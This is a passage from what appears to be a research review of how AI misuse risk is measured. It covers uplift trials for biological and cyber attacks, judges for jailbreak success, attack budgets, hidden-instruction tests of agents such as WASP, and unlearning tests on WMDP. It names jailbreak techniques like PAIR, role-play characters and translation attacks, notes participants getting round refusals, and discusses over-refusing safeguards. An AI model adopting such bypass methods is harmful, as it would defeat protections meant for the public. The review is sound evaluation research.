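They checked seven published analyses, each of a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. An incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, as they say, but it doesn't show an added risk on its own. In one of their examples, open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information is also on the public internet. A jailbreak transcript can contribute to step 4 at most, and only after somebody has done steps 2 and 3.

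Judgements about how much a model helps attackers go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They said they were assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it added safeguards because, without them, the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". This doesn't refute the 2024 judgement, which concerned weaker models, but that judgement should no longer be cited as current.

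The choice of comparison can also hide a real increase. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. Some trials compared the model with basic web search, while others gave the comparison group human experts or other software. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point keeps moving. If each of five successive models makes people 20% more capable than the one before, each step looks small, but together they multiply capability by about 2.5.

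### The trials of early 2024

Two early trials tested whether models helped people plan biological attacks on paper. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

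The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version, which had safeguards. The biologists' larger gain could therefore have come from their expertise, the lack of refusals, or chance. OpenAI also found that participants who had the model wrote longer and more complete answers, and suggested that they might just have written down more of what they found.

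In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, 12 teams of three played attackers for seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models with its safeguards on. Some teams got round the safeguards, but others met so many refusals that they went back to search engines. The teams with a model scored an average of 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams on a nine-point scale of how workable their plans were. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have appeared in 64% of such experiments.

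The trial had too few teams to detect a moderate effect. The published test statistic implies a margin of error of about one point either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. The best and worst of the four internet-only teams differed by 1.3 points.

An extra team, skilled at jailbreaking, wrote the highest-scoring plan. Mouton and colleagues examined the chat logs and attributed the score to the team's careful reading of published research rather than to its jailbreaks. The score is also hard to compare with the others because fewer experts graded this plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

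Walsh (2024) argued soon afterwards that both experiments were too limited for either report to be conclusive. The reports are now mainly of historical interest because their experiments used models from 2023.

### Better answers on paper

Later trials found much larger effects when the task was to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult questions and computer-based problems from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some had up to 13 hours for a task. Participants with access to several leading models of early and mid-2025 did far better than those with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had worked without models and for less time.

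Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted participants as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. The effect is large by either measure, although ten of the participants answered most of the questions.

The safeguards were on, but they seem to have stopped few people. According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of the participants with models reported little difficulty getting the information. In the results section, these people are described as giving no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence because some may have had trouble and not mentioned it. Some participants also had experience testing language models.

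On most of the benchmarks, the best model working alone scored higher than the people using models. On one set of biology questions, the best model scored 0.605 and the assisted participants scored 0.422. The participants may have been poor at using the models or at recognising when to trust them. The gap also means that this kind of trial mostly measures whether people can pass on a model's answer. When the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for one long task, participants with models scored about the same as those without (0.534 and 0.582).

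### The laboratory trial

METR (2026) published an account by someone who helped run the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. OpenAI's o3 had just outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and the organisers wanted to know whether a novice could turn such knowledge into laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a study by the research organisation Active Site. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model parts of working with viruses. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.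 Removing these classifiers does not remove a model's own training to refuse.

Four of the 77 people with access to language models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

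Other measures were more favourable to the models. Participants who had them did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for novices with the same models and training.

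Zhang and colleagues tested several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why one trial found a large effect and the other didn't. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model can supply the answer to a written question, but in a laboratory the participant has to do the work and notice when it has gone wrong. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

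### Computer attacks

Computer attacks should be easier to test, since the whole task happens on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers set 157 people three multi-stage challenges and gave half of them access to models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

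Most of the estimated benefits were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without a model. On the easiest one, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each challenge, which suggests that the models helped people get started and keep going.

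The safeguards were also on in this trial, and half of the participants with model access got refusals. Of those, 40% had to follow up at least three times. The results therefore reflect the safeguards as well as the models' abilities, and an attacker with a reliable jailbreak might have gained more.

### What developers report

AI companies run their own trials before releasing a model and summarise them in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift for novices in planning how to acquire biological weapons in its 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. This contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Zhang and colleagues also say that earlier trials of this kind had extremely small samples, such as eight to ten people. In their summary, they don't say whether the safeguards were on.

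Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports two further trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card, gives average virology scores of 0.27 without a model and up to 0.68 with Mythos Preview. Plans made with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Summaries of the card differ on the exact scores, so these are best read as approximate. The notes don't specify whether the safeguards were active, either.

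In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its next model, Mythos 5, could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. This is the company's overall assessment rather than the result of one trial, but it concerns skilled people with money, whom the large public trials mostly leave out.

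Outsiders often can't check such reports. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that system cards can leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Some of these omissions are deliberate because the details could be dangerous.

#### Almost no evidence on jailbroken output

None of the five trials by OpenAI, RAND, Zhang and colleagues and Active Site randomly assigned people to use a jailbroken model. OpenAI gave its biologists a model that didn't refuse, and Active Site switched off the classifiers. These trials may overstate what an attacker gets from a jailbreak, because some jailbreaks also make answers less accurate (the jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured). The other trials left the safeguards on and let participants get round them if they could, so those trials may understate what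 a skilled jailbreaker would get. When a jailbreak study reports a success rate of 90%, no trial therefore shows how much those successes would help anyone.

### How to read a trial that finds nothing

A null result, one with no statistically significant difference, could mean that the model gives little help. The Active Site trial offers some support for this. Models often gave participants wrong technical details, and people who used the models more did not succeed more often at the one task where the researchers could analyse this relationship. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models also became less confident that the models were useful, while those without them became more confident that models would have helped.

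But the trial was too small for its actual success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, and forecasters surveyed separately had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The RAND cyber trial had a similar problem with its harder challenges, since it is hard to detect a difference when nearly everyone in both groups fails.

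Recruiting more people would give uplift studies more statistical power, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, argues that they shouldn't aim for it. It recommends describing in detail how people use the model, arguing that regulators don't currently need a single yes or no. Such descriptions can explain a result, as the Active Site chat logs did, but they are less useful to a company that has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

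The participants may also have used the models badly. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little benefit in a trial but succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Another distinguished how much a model helps people now from how much it would help them after several years of practice, which people often confuse. Trials measure the current benefit, but a decision to release a model, especially one that people can download and keep, depends partly on the later benefit.

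*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, points out that researchers can't enrol terrorists, so they have to guess which of the participants' characteristics matter. Students may be less determined than real attackers, and employees of AI companies may be more technically skilled than many attackers.

Finally, newer models come out before trials of older ones are published. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not turn most untrained people into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is weak evidence about experienced biologists, and even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

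Some features of trials could make the help look larger than it is. For example, Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

### Should every correct dangerous answer count as a failure?

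One response is to treat any correct answer to a hazardous question as a failure of the safeguards, without waiting for evidence of uplift. GovAI similarly argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because long, rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules. Zhang and colleagues put the burden of proof on governments and developers, who should either show that a model doesn't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or protect it much better before wide release.

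A null result gives limited reassurance about a rare and irreversible harm, even if the trial was well run. A trial estimates the average effect on ordinary participants, whereas a catastrophe might take only one unusual person. If a model made a dangerous difference to one user in 1,000, a group of 77 would have about a 7% chance of including such a user. A trial also can't rule out methods of attack that it didn't include.

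One objection is that this rule counts too much. Much of what an attacker would need to know is also in textbooks, and students, doctors and security engineers ask about it for good reasons. Strict safeguards affect these people too. Anthropic said it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, so that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That percentage includes justified and mistaken interventions, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. If the information is easy to find by searching, refusing to give it may hinder legitimate users without making an attack any harder.

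The rule also makes attacks hard to compare. A jailbreak that extracts a textbook definition and one that extracts rare expert advice would each count as one success. Even a large uplift doesn't necessarily increase danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future version of the Active Site trial that found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which would be serious but is far less than a fivefold increase.

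As with wrong answers, whether to count a correct answer depends on what the tester wants to know. A correct answer is enough to show that refusal training failed, and training a model to refuse a broad class of questions would be reasonable where the possible harm is extreme. But counting such answers doesn't measure how much they help an attacker. A narrower rule would count only answers that go beyond what a competent search would find. Before a judge could apply it, an expert would have to write down what such an answer must contain.

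## What do stricter success criteria require, and what do they change?

Two research teams have specified what an answer to each harmful request must contain, and success rates fell sharply under these criteria. The criteria test whether an answer is complete, not whether it improves on a web search. Other proposals keep the same judge but change how researchers sample replies, choose requests or define success.

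### Marking replies against a checklist

For *GuidedBench*, Huang and colleagues collected 200 harmful questions, most reworded from older collections. For each question, they listed the things and steps that an attacker would need in a useful answer. The lists average 4.3 points, and six safety experts reviewed them. A language model checks which points appear in each reply, and an attack's score is the average share of points that its replies contain.

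They ran ten attacks on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of these attacks had claimed success rates above 90%, but the best one scored about 30%, averaged over the two small Llama models it could run on. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an attack that earned half the points on every question would score 50% here, while a judge that counts any substantial help as success might give it 100%. The questions also differed from those behind the earlier claims, and the team scored only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each reply.

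There is better evidence that checklists make judges more consistent. Three language models scored every reply, and their scores varied 76% to 88% less than under earlier scoring schemes. Two human experts labelled 700 replies and agreed with the main judge model on 97% and 95% of them, and with each other on 93%. This suggests that the model judges replies much as people do, but the agreement can't show that the checklists contain the right points.

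A stricter criterion can improve an attack's ranking as well as lower it, because the older judges made mistakes in both directions. They overrated translation attacks, where the model's replies often missed the point of the question. They underrated PAIR because the replies to it tend to include safety disclaimers, and they underrated the fictional framing attack because the resulting stories surround the harmful material with irrelevant detail.

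#### Checklists written by a model

Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, have a language model write the checklist. It splits each request into at most five sub-questions and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Further steps discard irrelevant sentences, match the rest to the sub-questions and score each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter. If sub-question *i* has weight *wᵢ* and score *sᵢ*, the total is

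*S* = Σ *wᵢ* *sᵢ*.

A total score of 0.25 or less is a failure, 0.75 or more is a full success, and anything in between is a partial success. In one example, a reply to a request for bomb-making instructions listed baking ingredients, described the assembly vaguely and left out detonation. The assembly description received a quarter of its 0.45 weight and the other parts received zero, so the total was 0.11.

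Two people reviewed 100 of these checklists and found 98 suitable. One of the other two was for a request to explain a false claim about an election. The model had written a sub-question that rewarded a reply for correcting the claim, which is the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

Chu and colleagues then re-scored five attacks on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, another standard collection. The table compares the scores from JailbreakBench's own judge with those from JADES for some of these attacks. LAA puts the request into a rigid template, and DSN is a variant of the string-searching attack GCG.

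| Attack and model | JailbreakBench judge | JADES, partial or full | JADES, full only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA on GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 69% | 14% |
| LAA on GPT-4 | 78% | 72% | 10% |
| LAA on Llama 2 7B | 90% | 49% | 6% |
| DSN on Llama 2 7B | 94% | 66% | 14% |
| PAIR on Vicuna 13B | 69% | 38% | 2% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 34% | 20% | 0% |

PAIR rarely got complete replies, and Chu and colleagues found a likely reason. PAIR rewords the request, which can change what it asks for. In one case, the new wording asked about a specific chemical compound instead of the kind of drug in the original request. Rewording can also change the word problems that Nikolić and colleagues used, which may partly explain why PAIR did so badly in their tests.

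The figures in the last column are probably too low. Three people labelled each of 400 replies, and JADES matched the majority on success or failure 98.5% of the time. But of the 117 replies that people rated as full successes, JADES rated 48 as only partial. People rated 46% of the successful replies as full successes, while the paper's precision and recall figures imply that JADES rated only about 28% that way. The finding that most successes are partial is therefore partly due to JADES being stricter than people.

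Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested JADES and five other judges on the same 400 replies. JADES again came first, but its agreement was 92.3%, down from the 98.5% Chu and colleagues had reported. Its lead over StrongREJECT was 2.8 points, while Chu and colleagues had reported a lead of more than nine points over every other method. Mu ran both methods on a Qwen model, whereas Chu and colleagues had used GPT-4o for JADES and a small trained model for StrongREJECT, so much of the original lead may have come from the difference in models.

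JADES also came first on 330 replies that Huang, Zhang and colleagues had collected for *JailMeter*, a rival judge that removes the parts of a reply irrelevant to the request before judging it. This result is more reassuring because a different team collected the replies. JADES was 95.2% accurate on them, though calling every reply a failure would have been 78% accurate.

The judge model also has to grade harmful text without refusing. When Chu and colleagues ran most of JADES on GPT-4.1, the verdicts agreed poorly with those from GPT-4o because GPT-4.1 often refused to process such text.

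#### Checking the facts

A reply can pass a checklist by naming a quantity even if the quantity is wrong. JADES has an optional extra step that splits a reply into factual claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Chu and colleagues tested this step on 200 replies to 50 questions with known answers. It raised JADES's accuracy in judging the replies from 85% to 97%. Calling every reply a failure would have been 72% accurate.

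The conditions were favourable because the known answers also came from Wikipedia. This kind of fact-checking works best for information that anyone can look up. It would be less useful for rare expert knowledge, where a correct answer is most likely to give an attacker real help.

Checklists also take more work than a general grading instruction, because experts have to write or review one for every request. A good checklist for a dangerous request contains part of the answer, so Huang and colleagues restrict access to theirs, which makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

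#### Scoring for a bounty

Some organisations reward outsiders who report jailbreaks, so they need a rule for which reports to accept. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes scoring modules for particular kinds of prohibited content, with a pass mark of 70% for a bounty submission. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains that each module scores how much prohibited content the model produced, from 0 to 100. The modules cover subjects such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. At least one is designed so that a generic list cannot reach the pass mark.

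With a fixed pass mark, researchers know in advance what they have to show, and 0DIN lets registered researchers test replies against it. But they can then optimise for the score, with the same risk of reward hacking as in automated attacks. A high score means the model produced a lot of prohibited content. It is good evidence that the model's safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure uplift.

### Human labels for every model and attack

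Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking a judge against independent human labels for several attacks, languages and styles of reply. This helps because a judge's error rates vary by attack and model. They add that the judge and the human labellers may find the same success rate but disagree about which replies succeeded, so researchers have to compare individual verdicts. They also suggest running the judge twice on the same replies and changing details that shouldn't matter, such as formatting.

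Stricter success criteria mainly require more labour. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled at least 105 replies for each of its 20 combinations of model and attack. With about 100 labels, an estimated error rate near 50% has a margin of about ten percentage points either way. A benchmark with ten attacks and 12 models would need about 12,000 labels to reach the same precision for each combination.

Labelling only the replies that the judge flagged, as that team did, takes less work but can't reveal the successes that the judge missed. To find those, people also have to read some of the replies it rejected. Most of those will be plain refusals, so a random sample may need to be large to contain many misses.

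### The same number of attempts

A fair comparison also requires giving attacks the same number of tries. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) did this for attacks of the same kind on each of 100 requests, and they gave the unaltered requests as many tries. They tested six models, from Vicuna to Claude Sonnet 4, and used HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

With no attack, the average success rate rose from 22.7% with five tries to 30.0% with 15, 34.3% with 36 and 36.8% with 80. The best of the attacks that disguise the request as another task reached 92.5% with 36 tries, so its wording made a difference. On the newer models, three attacks that tell the model to play a character did worse than plain requests. On GPT-4o they never succeeded, while plain requests succeeded 7% of the time. On Claude Sonnet 4 they succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 5% for plain requests.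 Luo and Han suspect that developers have since trained their models against these well-known characters.

Matching the number of attempts stops an attack from scoring higher merely because it had more tries, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors, so some of the rise for plain requests may be false alarms. Luo and Han also gave different kinds of attack different numbers of tries, from 5 to 80, so we can't tell from the rates which kind is best.

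Attacks that use the same number of replies can also take different amounts of effort. One attack may send a fixed text, while another needs a second model to reword the request or a long search beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this effort and showing how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. That curve would distinguish a model that complies on the first try from one that complies on the hundredth, even though both could have the same best-of-100 rate.

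### More than one flagged reply

Most studies count a request as broken as soon as the judge flags one reply, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends waiting for several. In that study, a flagged reply probably had a 22% chance of being harmful on average. If each flagged reply had that chance independently, the probability that the request was broken would be 22% with one flagged reply, 71% with five and about 95% with 12.

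In practice the confidence grows more slowly, because the judge may have made the same mistake about all 12. The rule would also exclude a request that produced only one harmful reply in thousands, even though that reply is a real failure of the safeguards. Having a person read a few flagged replies for each request avoids both problems. Reading five replies for each of 100 requests means reading 500 in total, which most research groups can manage.

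### Comparing each request with and without an attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, accounts for requests that models answer even without a jailbreak. It has 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. MLCommons sent each request to eight open models as written, and again after applying known jailbreaks to it. The results cover 11 attacks. The benchmark's main measure, the resilience gap, is the percentage of replies that are safe without an attack minus the percentage that are safe with one.

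The judge is a group of language models that also checks for refusals and decodes disguised text before scoring it. It gives each reply two separate scores from 0 to 2, one for "legitimization" (whether the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable) and one for "enablement" (whether it gives practical help). In nine categories, a 2 on either score makes the reply unsafe. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts. A reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it is therefore unsafe.

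The share of unsafe replies rose 7.6 points, from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. Under attack, the unsafe rates for violent crime and sexual content were almost the same, at 16.7% and 17.7%. Without an attack, they were 1.6% and 20.3%. The jailbreaks had therefore made models much less safe on violent crime and slightly safer on sexual content, which an ordinary attack success rate would not have shown.

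The average gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, though this may be slightly high because MLCommons had used one of them to choose the attacks' settings. Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreak and refused, or not understood the altered request. The judge may also have failed to decode a harmful reply. MLCommons says it can't distinguish between these explanations from its results.

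#### How MLCommons checked the judge

MLCommons checked the judge against human labels on 859 replies from 12 models under ten attacks, or about seven replies for each pairing of model and attack. Nine people labelled the first 40. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. One person labelled the rest. MLCommons also used these labels to choose the judge, which tends to make its measured error rates lower than they would be on new replies.

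On the labelled set, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies, but that rate can't hold for the whole benchmark. If it did, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies, but it flagged only 18.7% even under attack. Putting the published error rates into the correction formula gives a negative success rate, which is impossible. The labelled set probably had a larger share of confusing replies and fewer plain refusals than the benchmark.

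The judge's error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown. MLCommons notes that replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge than replies to plain requests, so using the same judge for both doesn't cancel its errors. If the judge's rate of wrongly flagged replies were eight percentage points higher for jailbreaks than for plain requests, that alone could produce the average gap. The larger gaps, such as the 15 points for violent crime, would take a bigger difference in error rates to explain. MLCommons has withheld each model's results by category until it can publish them with margins of error.

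### Choosing requests that are easy to judge

Another approach is to narrow the problem so that judges can grade replies more accurately. Schwinn and other researchers called for this in the title of a 2025 paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. *A Coin Flip for Safety* applies the idea to the choice of requests. To build its benchmark, ReliableBench, the researchers ranked 100 requests by how accurately four judges had graded the replies, and kept the top 41. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from either 57% (the figure in the paper's text) or 53% (the figure in a caption).

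An accuracy of 70% is still low. If a judge were right about 70% of harmful replies and 70% of harmless ones, an attack with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 34% of the time. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the gain. They did check that the chosen requests were easier to judge across different models and attacks.

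Choosing easy cases changes what is measured. The same paper warns that safety tests may already favour harms that judges recognise easily and overlook subtler ones, such as propaganda. ReliableBench favours easily recognised harms by design. The success rate may also change, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found that unambiguously harmful requests were harder to jailbreak than those in StrongREJECT.

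Using only requests that are easier to judge may be acceptable for comparing two attacks, as long as researchers claim only that one attack did better on these requests. Nikolić and colleagues accepted a similar limitation when they used mathematics, which gave them an answer key. But requests chosen this way are a poor sample for estimating how often a model will help with harmful requests in general. JudgeStressTest, released alongside ReliableBench, contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges had graded correctly. Developers can use it to test whether a new judge handles the cases that ReliableBench leaves out.

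### Success as a recorded event

Testers can sometimes check whether an attack on an AI agent succeeded without judging whether the agent's output is harmful. They can plant a secret in a file that the agent can read, then search its output for the secret. They can also check whether the agent changed a test file or called a tool it was told not to use. A program can detect each of these events, much as it can compare two labels from an image classifier.

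The result of such a check depends on which event the tester counts as success. MLCommons describes WASP, a test of whether instructions hidden in web pages can take over an agent. WASP separates diverting the agent from the user's task from completing the attacker's goal. An agent may follow the attacker's instructions and fail only because it lacks the skill to complete the goal. A check of the final outcome would record that as a failed attack, although a more capable agent with the same weakness might succeed. *MobileJailBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, similarly records whether the agent took up the harmful goal, whether it did something risky and whether harmful consequences followed.

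Recorded events can mislead in other ways:

- A search for the exact secret misses an agent that translates or encodes it.
- An agent may change a file by accident, so testers also need to run the task without an attack.
- The check says nothing about harm that the tester didn't think to record.
- A planted secret has no value, so revealing it shows that the agent can leak information but not how much damage a real leak would do.

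Event checks are also little help with the original jailbreak problem. When a model explains how to make a weapon, the only recorded event is that it produced text, so someone still has to decide whether the text is dangerous.

### Partial answers can be dangerous

Most of these proposals lower success rates, and they risk lowering them too far. A reply that gives four of five necessary steps isn't a full success, but it could be enough for someone who already knows the fifth. A user can also split a task into several questions and combine the partial answers into a complete set of instructions, which scoring each reply separately would miss.

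Checklists can understate this danger because they usually don't measure how hard each point would be to find elsewhere. In GuidedBench every point counts equally, because Huang and colleagues decided that weighting the points by risk would be too subjective. On a four-point list, a reply with three commonplace facts therefore scores 75%, while a reply with only the rare, crucial fact scores 25%. The MLCommons rubric has a similar limit, since general background information earns a 1 for enablement and so doesn't make a reply unsafe by itself.

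Chu and colleagues say that JADES's tendency to mark full successes as partial does little practical harm. That is reasonable when researchers are ranking attacks and the judge is equally strict with all of them, but less so when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. MLCommons tuned its judge to err toward overstating success instead.

Counting every partial answer as a success would bring back the inflated rates that the stricter criteria were meant to correct. Nguyen and colleagues suggest separately reporting the degree of compliance, the severity of the harm and the resources the attack required. An average score of 30% on a benchmark such as GuidedBench could mean complete answers to 30% of the questions, or 30% of the points on every question and no complete answers. Reporting how many replies were failures, partial answers and complete answers would distinguish the two.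 Researchers would still need an expert who knows what is missing from the partial answers to determine which ones are dangerous.

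## When an unlearned model answers correctly, did it remember or guess?

Most tests of unlearning use multiple-choice questions that a program can mark, which avoids having to judge open-ended replies. The usual one is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the four-choice test that supplied the biology questions for the jailbreak tax experiments. It has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

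Researchers usually give the same four-option multiple-choice questions to the original model, to the unlearned model, and to the unlearned model again after an attack. If accuracy drops to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, after unlearning and rises again after the attack, they conclude that the model still had the knowledge. The grading program scores every letter correctly, but a letter doesn't show how the model got the answer. The model may have guessed, known the fact from another source, or picked up a clue from the wording of the options.

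### Allowing for lucky guesses

A simple formula turns accuracy into an estimate of knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Its expected accuracy *a* is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

*k* = (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75.

The table applies this to an invented example.

| | Accuracy | Estimated share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
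| Original model | 64% | 52% |
| After unlearning | 28% | 4% |
| After the attack | 46% | 28% |

The attack restored 72% of the model's original raw accuracy (46/64), but only 54% of its original knowledge according to the corrected figures (28/52).

On all 1,273 biology questions, a model that guesses every answer would usually score within about 2.4 percentage points of the 25% expected by chance, but on a set of 100 questions it could easily be eight points off. So a small rise in accuracy after an attack may be luck if the test is small.

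The formula's weak point is its assumption that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. If a model knows no answers but can always rule out two of the four options, it will score 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers. That might be fair, since ruling out wrong answers can take knowledge of the subject, but it is harder to defend when the model uses clues unrelated to the subject.

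### Clues in the options

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Applying the formula to that score would imply that 28% of the answers were known, the same share as for the attacked model in the example above.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They needed to know whether a low score meant that a model really lacked the knowledge. To find questions whose answer options gave away the right choice, they showed three other models the four options without the question. These models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice what random guessing would give. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 questions that all three models got right as shortcut questions and kept the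 other 868 as a "robust" set.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their model, unfiltered text | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Their model, milder of two filters | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% |

Every model did much better on the shortcut questions. The filtered model got more than half of them right, even though it was trained on little of the relevant biology. Including these questions made filtering look less effective than it was, since filtering removed 42% of the model's accuracy above chance on the full set but 51% on the robust set. Shortcut questions could similarly make an unlearned model seem to retain more knowledge than it does.

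The split between the two sets is rough. Some shortcut questions may require knowledge. One asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves, and a model that knows textbook virology could reject the three wrong options without seeing the question. The robust set also still contains clues. Subtracting the 405 shared successes from each model's total shows that the three models got 27% to 34% of the robust questions right from the options alone.

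A low score can also mean that a model isn't used to multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust set, so the gap between them remained.

The researchers' failed attempt to strengthen the filtering suggests that scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers so that the technical content was false, then trained models on the results. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that training on text that resembled biology writing helped the models exploit clues in the test. Another possibility is that the rewriting left some true statements in place, since one set of instructions told Claude to preserve common knowledge.

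#### Scoring without the options

One way to remove these clues is to hide the options. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 1,076 of the questions, leaving out those that make no sense without options, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice. They measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer, adjusted for length, and took the most probable as its choice. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 46.3% this way, compared with 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test.

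Removing the answer options makes guessing harder, but also makes the test harder for a model that knows a fact and expects different wording. The 26-point drop therefore doesn't mean that the model had been guessing on a quarter of the questions. The scoring method can determine whether an attack on an unlearned model seems to have worked.

#### A small sample from cybersecurity

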